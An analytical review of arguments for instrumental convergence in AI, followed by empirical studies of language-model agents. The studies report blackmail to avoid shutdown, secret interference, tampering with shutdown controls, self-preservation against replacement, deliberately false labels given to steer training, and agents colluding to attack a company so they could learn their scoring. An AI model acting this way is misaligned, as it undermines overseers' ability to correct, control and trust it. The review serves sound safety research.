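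An agent can also have a reason to care about one particular act, as a person may refuse to lie. Suppose an agent assigns a history the value 0 if the agent ever disables its off switch, and otherwise the value of the final state, which is always positive. This agent will not disable the switch as long as it has any alternative, however many futures disabling it would open up. But the goal penalizes only that act, so if the agent prefers the final states it can reach while running, it may still try to talk people out of using the switch.

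## From most possible goals to the goals agents have

Few agents with randomly drawn goals would refuse on principle to disable an off switch, but developers do not draw an AI's goals at random. They choose the training data and the rewards, and they test the AI before releasing it. Applying a result about random goals to an agent that somebody has built therefore requires an argument about how that agent got its goals.

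### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would pursue those things. Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim is strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence.

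| Result | Which agents | What they pursue | How far they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Those with most permutations of any reward function | Acts that keep more long-run futures open | Not specified |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Those that care less about a region than about what its resources would gain them elsewhere | Resources from that region | At least one act of gathering, and nearly everything in the Bit Universe |
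| Gallow | Random agents | Predictable acts, later choices and, in many simple cases, their present desires | Often only slightly more than chance |
| Tarsney | Random agents | The more powerful of two positions, when his definitions can rank them | Near-total power, if the cost and risk are low enough |

All four results establish Goal Pursuit for the agents and situations they cover, but none establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for real-world agents. Tarsney comes closest, because near-total power over outcomes would include power over people, but he doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals or a good chance of gaining such power.

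### Resisting shutdown and seeking control

Thorstad also argues that the 2021 theorem supports the wrong premise. The theorem may help show that a machine trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, which is a common answer to the objection that people could switch off a dangerous machine. But this answer assumes that the machine is already trying to disempower humanity, and convergence was supposed to explain why it would try.

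Turner and colleagues have a partial defence, because their theorem covers most goals, not only dangerous ones. If a machine with a harmless goal resists being switched off, it may come into conflict with its operators for that reason alone. Thorstad accepts that this would lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for staying on. The argument lacks that premise, which isn't obvious, because a machine might also stay on by hiding a copy of itself or by being so useful that nobody wants to switch it off.

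Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that even the claim about shutdown is too broad. The relevant situations are those in which a machine's staying on would lead to a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would make many goals harder to achieve. For example, a machine whose goal is to win chess tournaments against people needs people to play against.

The fork from earlier sections shows how much this could matter. With shutdown on the left and three outcomes on the right, 75 per cent of random agents stay on. If staying on also causes a catastrophe that every agent dislikes by two standard deviations of value, the share falls to 18 per cent. A majority therefore stays on only if the agents don't much mind the catastrophe, and whether real agents would mind it depends on their goals.

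### Goals an agent might have had

A more basic objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will act from permutations of a goal. Thorstad calls them "motivationally inert". In his example, an agent in the two-room environment shuts down because it values shutdown at 3, the left bench and window at 2 each, the right bench and window at 1 each, and everything else at 0.

There are 1,680 ways to distribute those eight values among the states. If the agent maximises average reward, staying on is better in 1,210 of them (72 per cent), shutting down is better in 321, and the two tie in 149. But the agent has only one of these goals, and under that goal, shutting down is better.

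The count would still matter if the agent could easily have had one of the other goals. Its wish to shut down would then be a lucky accident, and slightly different training would probably have produced an agent that stays on. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of the argument, and he answers it with an example about himself.

Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. He might have been a different person with other parents, genes and upbringing, but he doesn't believe he could easily have had the swapped values. If his options also include blackmail, valued at −150, and murder, valued at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options favour a crime. A longer list of crimes would bring that share close to 100 per cent, but adding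 crimes to the list hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

The example works because his values are connected. Whatever made him averse to robbery also made him averse to blackmail and murder, and a permutation reassigns values without regard to that connection. For an AI, the question is whether training connects the values of different outcomes in a similar way, including outcomes that never came up in training.

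Thorstad expects that it would in a superintelligent agent. He thinks such an agent would need "far less than perfect capacity for moral learning" to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This is less convincing than the street example, because an agent might work out what is morally better without wanting it. The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone wouldn't make the agent want it.

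### Training methods that can produce many goals

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) make the idea that an agent could have had other goals more concrete. They study any procedure that turns an adjustable setting into a decision, which could be an entire training process with the reward function as the setting.

Suppose some settings make the procedure choose an outcome from a set A, and others make it choose from a set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if any setting that leads to A can be turned into one that leads to B by rearranging its values. If there are *n* ways to do this, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting, then among the permutations of any setting, at least *n* times as many lead to B as to A.

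In a simplified Pac-Man game, the player can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six orders and a fruit is best in the other four. A procedure that picks one of the three endings at random also survives two times in three, so the majority doesn't depend on choosing well. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

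Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items can make it leave. A better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and it will leave the first room to get a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in that room. If the key is worth more, the algorithm may stay, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, and that for most reward functions such methods would eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

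This is a good answer to the charge that permutations are irrelevant. A training method that can teach many tasks must be able to produce many goals, so the other goals were available. But the same flexibility allows developers to choose among them. A piano that can play many tunes can also produce far more noise, but pianists don't press keys at random. Whether developers can choose well is a separate question. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that anyone will build an unaligned AI that seeks power over the world.

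### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals that are consistent with an agent's training. They assume that the agent learns a goal for which its behaviour was optimal in every state it visited during training. Many goals may meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

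Suppose the trained agent reaches a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and neither shutdown nor anything else it can reach from there came up in training. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state that the agent could keep revisiting gives a new goal. The new goal fits the training as well as the old one, because the swap affects only states that didn't come up in training. A sufficiently patient agent with the new goal carries on.

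If the agent could revisit *n* states often enough, each goal that leads it to shut down can be matched with *n* others that lead it to avoid shutdown. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals then lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 99 per cent if *n* is 99.

This is the strongest formal reply to Thorstad, because it counts only goals that are consistent with what the agent did in training. But it depends on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar state, the most important being that every compatible goal is equally likely. That assumption fits CoinRun poorly, because the agent's goal there, though unintended, was far from random. In the new level, the agent kept following a simple rule that had worked before. If goals usually carry over in this way, swapping the values of two unfamiliar states will often produce a goal that no realistic training would instil.

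The proof also requires that the agent never encountered the shutdown state in training. If developers include shutdown in training, the swap may change which behaviour was optimal during training, and the proof no longer applies.

Finally, no reward can be negative, and an agent that shuts down collects a reward for it only once, while an agent that stays on can collect rewards repeatedly. (In the two-room environment, an agent that had shut down went on collecting the same reward forever.) Suppose an agent that stays on can settle in any of three states, and that at a discount rate of 0.9, collecting the reward there forever is worth as much as collecting it ten times. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, only one agent in 4,000 shuts down. If they are uniform between −1 and 0, 86 per cent shut down, because every further step adds another negative reward. Changing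 the sign of the rewards can therefore reverse the result without changing the number of states.

### Goals that training gets wrong

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers AI systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. If such a system sometimes plans in pursuit of goals its designers didn't intend, he argues, we should expect it by default to seek power they didn't intend either, at least on some inputs. This argument doesn't rely on random goals. He presents its conclusion as an empirical claim that can have exceptions. For example, a system that runs a power grid might secretly favour one town without ever considering a plan to gain more control.

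He describes two ways goals go wrong. Designers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded the AI for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing. Or designers may select systems that behave well without controlling why they do so. If a green arrow always marks the exit of a maze in training, an AI may learn to look for green arrows, and it will keep looking for them when the exit is somewhere else.

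Goals of this kind are closely related to what the designers wanted, so a random draw is a poor model of them. Whether they lead to power-seeking depends on how much an agent must give up to gain power. Carlsmith points out that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This is compatible with Gallow's remark that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because becoming one usually takes far more effort than crossing a street. A more capable AI could more often be able to gain power with little effort.

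Carlsmith's claim is weaker than it may sound. To count as safe from power-seeking in his strictest sense, a system must not seek unintended power on *any* physically possible input, so it could fail because of a situation that will never arise. He treats its behaviour on the inputs it actually receives as a further problem, which he argues will also be hard to solve.

Thorstad replies that unintended goals differ greatly in how much harm they do. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or want something else so much that it would disempower them to get it. He thinks the known examples of unintended goals fall well short of that, and many involve very simple systems. In one, an agent rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry put a bucket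 over its head and stopped watering them.

He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. Thorstad is right that the degree of misalignment matters, but this conversation is weak evidence about it. As Carlsmith had noted, the main difficulty is making a system *pursue* what people want, rather than making it understand what they want. A system that understood human values without sharing them could give the same answer.

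Carlsmith considers the more hopeful possibility that training will teach systems not to look for plans that involve seizing power, since developers will penalise such behaviour whenever they see it. Richard Ngo and colleagues give a reason for doubt in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). A system with unintended goals might behave well to avoid a penalty. It would then earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. Training could therefore strengthen a dangerous goal without anyone choosing it at random. This argument assumes a system that already has such goals and understands its supervision, so it doesn't show how often training would go wrong.

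### Doing without a distribution of goals

Some recent arguments are meant to avoid the question of which goals are likely. Thorstad examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. Under Thornley's assumptions, any agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press, and any agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one.

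Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. The chance that its shutdown button is pressed is 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone and 10 per cent if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7 on average and interfering is worth 9.4, so the agent interferes. This assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. If it counted tampering as a loss of more than 2.4, it would leave the button alone.

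The theorem needs no distribution of goals because its conclusion is conditional on the agent's preference. To conclude that many agents will prevent shutdown, one still has to argue that many prefer to stay on and don't mind interfering. Thorstad adds that an agent's preferences can depend on what it is asked to do. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when he asks.

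Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, takes a different approach and replies to Gallow directly. Clark imagines an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no chance that human intervention would correct a mistake. Any possibility that people will override the agent then lowers its expected success. If the chance of an override is 5 per cent and an override would reduce the value it achieves by 100 units, that possibility lowers its expected value by 5 units, whatever those units measure. Clark concludes that Gallow's doubts about how to distribute goals don't affect the argument.

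That is correct, but the argument supports only Goal Realization. It shows that a weaker veto would be useful to such an agent, other things being equal. If weakening the veto meant losing 8 units, the agent would do better to leave it in place. Clark concedes this, writing that direction without magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The conditions also partly take the place of a distribution, because they exclude agents that are unsure of their goals. Clark accepts that the incentive can reverse for those agents, and the paper describes how common settled goals really are as contested.

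Clark's more original point is that even an AI with good goals may have little reason not to manipulate the few people who can override it. An AI that wants everyone to flourish has a strong reason not to exterminate humanity, but if 1,000 of 8 billion people can override it, their welfare makes up only about one part in eight million of the total. The argument assumes that manipulation would harm only these overseers, which is doubtful because everyone else could suffer from losing control of the AI. Even so, Clark identifies a danger that can arise from a goal many people would approve of, which is more informative than the general claim that a veto hinders the agent subject to it.

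*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that scenarios about convergence tend to assume a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else it pursues, whereas humans and other evolved agents have no single utility function. The theorems can still apply to an agent with several goals if it can combine them into one ranking of outcomes. An agent with no such ranking falls outside Clark's argument and Tarsney's, but it may still fall under Turner and Tadepalli's, which doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. The objection therefore works against some of the proofs, but it doesn't show that agents without a single goal won't seek power.

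### What "default" means

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that existential catastrophe might be the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. The phrase has at least three meanings. It can mean the most likely result, which is how the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the claim. It can mean what to expect if nobody succeeds in giving the machine a particular goal. Or it can mean a tendency that persists unless somebody removes it, in the way that a car parked on a hill tends to roll down, although most parked cars stay put because their drivers use the handbrake.

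Tarsney calls a behavior a "default tendency" if most possible goals would make it rational. He says the argument for catastrophe then needs two more premises, neither of which he defends. The first is that developers would find it hard to be confident they had trained the tendency out, and the second is that a superhuman agent that sought power would endanger humanity. He says it is unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be difficult.

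Gallow considers a machine whose desires nobody has carefully designed. For each of the three biases he found, he thinks it is unclear whether the bias makes human extinction more likely. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim about the default outcome, and that the convergence thesis is "mostly false".

Gallow's conclusion about weak support follows from his results, but his verdict of "mostly false" does not. He bases that verdict on the fact that, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which random agents are no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom claimed convergence for a wide range of situations, not all. To refute him, Gallow would have to show that the exceptions are common among the situations that matter, and he says he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to situations.

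A catastrophe can be likely even when each act that would cause it is unlikely. Gallow compares exterminating humanity with gardening or dancing, as if it were one act among many. Suppose instead that an agent has 100 equally predictable plans that share no outcomes, and that 60 of them would ruin the conditions people need to live, each in its own way. Under Gallow's conditions, if all the values come from the same normal distribution, each plan has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, so 60 per cent of random agents choose a catastrophic plan without having to converge on any one of them. If only five of the plans were catastrophic, the figure would be 5 per cent. With random goals, the likelihood of catastrophe can depend mainly on how many of the available plans are catastrophic, and Gallow's theorems don't provide that number.

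Tarsney remarks that the exact odds may matter less than the stakes, since a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". This is a fair reply to anyone who is reassured by Gallow's conclusion, because a catastrophe doesn't have to be the most likely outcome to justify precautions. But a 50 per cent chance that reflects only an observer's ignorance is not evidence of danger. In a one-off choice between two acts, Gallow's random agents are as likely to protect people as to harm them.

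The chance that a real agent avoids shutdown depends on how often training fails and how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown when it does. Suppose training teaches nine in ten agents to accept shutdown, and the tenth ends up with a goal drawn as Krakovna and Kramar assume, which gives it a 99 per cent chance of avoiding shutdown. About 10 per cent of agents would then avoid it. If training failed for one agent in 1,000, the share would be about 0.1 per cent. The theorem gives only the 99 per cent figure, so the failure rate has to be estimated by studying trained systems.

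## What AI agents do when their situation is changed

Researchers have begun to measure how often language-model agents resist shutdown or take resources they shouldn't. These agents are language models that can act through tools such as email or a command line. Experimenters can put one model in several situations to see whether the situation affects what it does. They can also keep the situation fixed and give the model many unrelated final goals, to see whether different goals lead to the same means. Most experiments so far have varied the situation, although instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with different goals.

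### A threat of replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, a model learns from the emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers compared four versions: a threat of replacement, a conflict between the company's plans and the model's assigned goal, both, and neither. The last is the control, since it gives the model nothing to protect.

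Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study tested 16 models and made a harmful act the only way to preserve the goal. The study therefore shows what models do when they have no good alternative, which may differ greatly from what they do in ordinary work. The four versions change whether the model's goal is under threat. A test of convergence would repeat them with many unrelated goals.

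*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests and that shutdown would end its ability to do so, which is Bostrom's argument for survival. The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which an AI advises people about ethical dilemmas. In the same scenario, with the same assigned goal, the trained model considered blackmail and rejected it, so the goal and the situation can't have determined the choice by themselves. This training cut misconduct across three such scenarios from 22 per cent to about zero. Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, scores 0 per cent on these tests.

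Newer models still misbehave in other scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran 12 models 20 times each as research assistants on a project that included an experiment they might object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 times in secret. The other 11 models all interfered openly in some runs, but there was only one case of secret interference in their 220 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates don't show how common such behaviour is. In the run they describe most fully, the background material supplied part of the motive by saying that the model had already objected.

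### Scarce food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents gather food. They gave the agents the rules but no goal. Energy is a bottleneck because every act uses it. Moving uses two units, staying still uses one, and an agent that runs out dies.

In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o killed the other agent for its energy in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. So the same scarcity led different models to act in opposite ways. Every rate in the paper's tables is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model.

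In another test, the researchers told the agents to fetch treasure. When the path was safe, the models complied 94 per cent of the time on average. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill them, the average fell to 65 per cent, and four of the eight models complied only a third of the time.

The refusal to cross the poison fits poorly with the theory of a convergent drive to survive, although it looks like evidence for one. In that theory, survival is a means, so an agent should give it up when its goal requires dying. An agent that wants only the treasure gains nothing by staying alive without reaching it. Its refusal makes more sense if it values survival for its own sake or has learned to act as a person would. The study also gave the agents only this one goal, so we can't tell from it whether other goals would have led to the same behaviour.

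### A blocked route

The most carefully controlled of the recent experiments, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), gave ten models seven ordinary office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine shuts down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or tampering with the shutdown controls. Each model did every task three times in each of eight situations, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent).

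| Situation | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes described in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

In two of these situations, the agents were allowed to take the shortcut. They took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is good evidence that they took it because it helped. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, but agents still left the shortcut alone in 173 of the 210 runs where that route was blocked. Higher stakes had no visible effect. If the agents had been weighing success against breaking a rule, more of them should have broken it when success was more valuable.

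How often agents took shortcuts depended at least as much on the model as on the situation. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each.

The seven tasks gave the agents different objectives, but each task also had its own setting and shortcut, so goal and situation changed together. Wiedermann-Möller and his co-authors accept that their evidence doesn't establish convergence across final goals. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without a long-term goal, and adding the goal raised the rate of scheming more than anything else they changed. But the goals were things like self-preservation, so the agents didn't have to derive them from anything else.

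Agents can also be drawn to a usually useful object even when they don't need it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a small grid world where a locked door blocks the way to the goal. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour. An observer who saw only the version with the door would have credited the agent with more instrumental reasoning than it had.

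### A better replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly higher on standard tests. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model voted to keep the old system in the first role and to replace it in the second.

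The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40 per cent. As a control, the models also judged the cases as outsiders. Their votes as the replacement mostly matched these judgements, but the most biased models voted differently as the system in use. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from models favouring themselves when they were the system in use.

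The researchers varied the model's role but not its goal. An agent that wanted the company's work done well would have a reason to step aside for a better system. Its own survival would serve that goal only if the replacement would do the work worse or pursue a different goal. The results therefore fit at least as well with a model that argues for whichever side it is given as with one that protects itself to achieve a goal.

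A low score doesn't always show good judgement either. In a further test with real systems and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some whose published scores were lower than its own.

### Changing what an answer leads to

Lynch and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that isolates the effect of consequences. They showed models 18 transcripts in which another AI refused its operator's instructions, and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. In a second version, they said the same about transcripts labelled "compliant", and in a third they gave no such information. They collected 90 answers per model for each version.

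| Model | Correct label would train the refusal away | Wrong label would train it away | No stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, wrong labels | 85.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, wrong labels | 74.4% | 3.3% | Not compared here |

The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the difference comes from the effect the models expected their answers to have. They gave false answers to protect behaviour they approved of. This resembles Bostrom's second convergent means, keeping the same final goal, although the prompt didn't make clear whether the training would affect the model itself or another one.

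Four models from other companies gave wrong labels between 1 and 14 per cent of the time in the first version. The refusals concerned surveillance of citizens and experiments that distress AI systems, which the researchers chose as subjects because Claude models tend to care about them. The gap may therefore reflect a difference in values, which would make it a case of instrumental divergence. A fair comparison would need transcripts about subjects the other models care about. The researchers did not assign or vary the models' goals.

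The models' behaviour also depended on the options they had. When they could decline to give a label, the Claude models mostly did so, and their rate of wrong labels in the first version fell to between 4 and 27 per cent.

### More training by reward

Another design keeps the situations fixed and changes the model's training. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about behaviour such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding misconduct. A second model judges whether each answer shows instrumental reasoning. The benchmark therefore measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do.

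Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the benchmark on 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The rate of instrumental reasoning was 25 per cent after the model had learned from examples and 38 per cent after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, and ended at 12 per cent. Compared with the first version, the last no longer showed instrumental reasoning on 13 tasks but newly showed it on three.

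These figures depend heavily on the judge, GPT-4o. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with it on 69 per cent of answers on average, 55 per cent at the peak and 88 per cent at the end. A judge that never found any instrumental reasoning would have agreed about as often (68, 54 and 88 per cent), so the second judge gives almost no support to the rise and fall in instrumental reasoning.

At most, the study is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental reasoning. It doesn't test whether agents with different goals choose the same means, because its 76 tasks change the goal and the scenario together.

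### Imitation of stories

One rival explanation is that models imitate what they have read. Many stories describe machines that fight for survival, and people often write about staying alive. Masumori and Ikegami favour this explanation for their own results. They may have encouraged the imitation by telling each agent in its prompt who its descendants were and asking for its "thoughts and feelings".

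In another test, the agents were told that they were players in a simulation game. The rules and the energy stayed the same, but GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50 per cent to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. If each figure comes from six trials, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's about 8 per cent of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues tested imitation more directly. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A different name may lead the model to play a different character, but it gives an agent no new reason to protect its goal. The researchers also trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about well-behaved AIs. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't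 about blackmail.

Imitation therefore explains much of the behaviour in the blackmail scenarios. It explains less of the result in the labelling experiment, where reversing one stated consequence changed the answer while the story stayed the same. A model could still have learned this way of reasoning about consequences from stories. But imitation doesn't make the behaviour harmless, because a character that reasons about means will choose them much as any other agent with the same goal would.

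### Unclear instructions

A model may also avoid shutdown because its instructions appear to require it to finish the task. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. When the instructions were to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the work, Grok 4 still avoided it 67 per cent of the time. When the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent. Thorstad, who discusses the experiment, thinks most of the results for the other 12 models are evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

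Clearer instructions also helped in other experiments. When Migliarini and colleagues told two versions of the model Qwen3-30B to accept replacement, the rate of self-preservation fell from 77 to 32 per cent in the standard version, and from 33 to 3 per cent in one trained to reason at length before answering.

But the blocked-route results don't depend on vague rules. The rules in that situation forbade the shortcut, and agents took it 37 times, compared with 14 times when the rules were vague and the official route was open. A review confirmed 83 shortcut cases, and in 69 the agent had opened the relevant rules first. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, reminding them of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

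### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better in order to pass, or worse because its actions have no real consequences. When Migliarini and colleagues added the words "This is an evaluation", the rate of self-preservation fell from 33 to 20 per cent in the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B and rose from 77 to 79 per cent in the standard version. Tests may therefore underestimate self-preservation in models that reason at length.

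Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models clearly mentioned the possibility of a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs of the office tasks, and the agent took the shortcut in one of those 11. In the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility in 12 of 20 runs. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show whether the two behaviors are related. A model may also have suspected a test without saying so, and these counts can't detect that.

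Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and could not confidently extend the results of any of them to real use. They rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is low.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, agents built by the AI company OpenAI did damage outside a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scoring worked.

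The agents pursued the same means despite having many different tasks, which looks like convergence, but they probably shared the further goal of a good score. All the tasks belonged to one evaluation, and the agents expected the same scoring program to judge them. Students sitting different exams would likewise all want to see the marking scheme if one examiner marked every paper. Information about the scoring was a bottleneck for any agent that wanted to pass, whatever its task.

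The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that errors in the evaluation had made impossible. This matches the office experiment, where blocking the official route had the largest effect. However, the incident had no control condition in which the same agents were given only solvable tasks or were told in advance how the scoring worked.

The agents also did not decide independently. They shared ideas and gave one another work. In a sample of 30 agents, METR found nine whose assignments traced back to a single organiser. Seven hundred agents joining an attack is therefore much weaker evidence of convergence than 700 independent decisions would be.

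### One training, many copies

Shared training may also explain why so many agents wanted the same thing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that one internal OpenAI model produced most of the activity and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced roughly 5 per cent. If training gave every copy of a model a strong wish to score well, their agreement is little evidence of what agents with different goals would do. The second model is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the same company trained both.

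Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. That would be odd for an agent that cared only about its own score, and it suggests that the copies shared an aim. But some of them believed that the scoring program would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little reason to be careful, like the random agents that gamble at any odds because they have nothing to lose.

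The office experiment also suggests that training affects whether a model takes shortcuts. Ten models faced the same situations, and two from the same company took two-thirds of the shortcuts. If the situation alone had determined the choice, the models should have behaved more alike.

To distinguish the effects of shared training from convergence, researchers could give copies of one model unrelated final goals in the same situation, including some goals that the supposed means can't serve. In the OpenAI case, some copies would need a goal that didn't depend on their score. If those copies also tried to find out how the scoring worked, they would more likely be following a habit from training than pursuing a convergent means.
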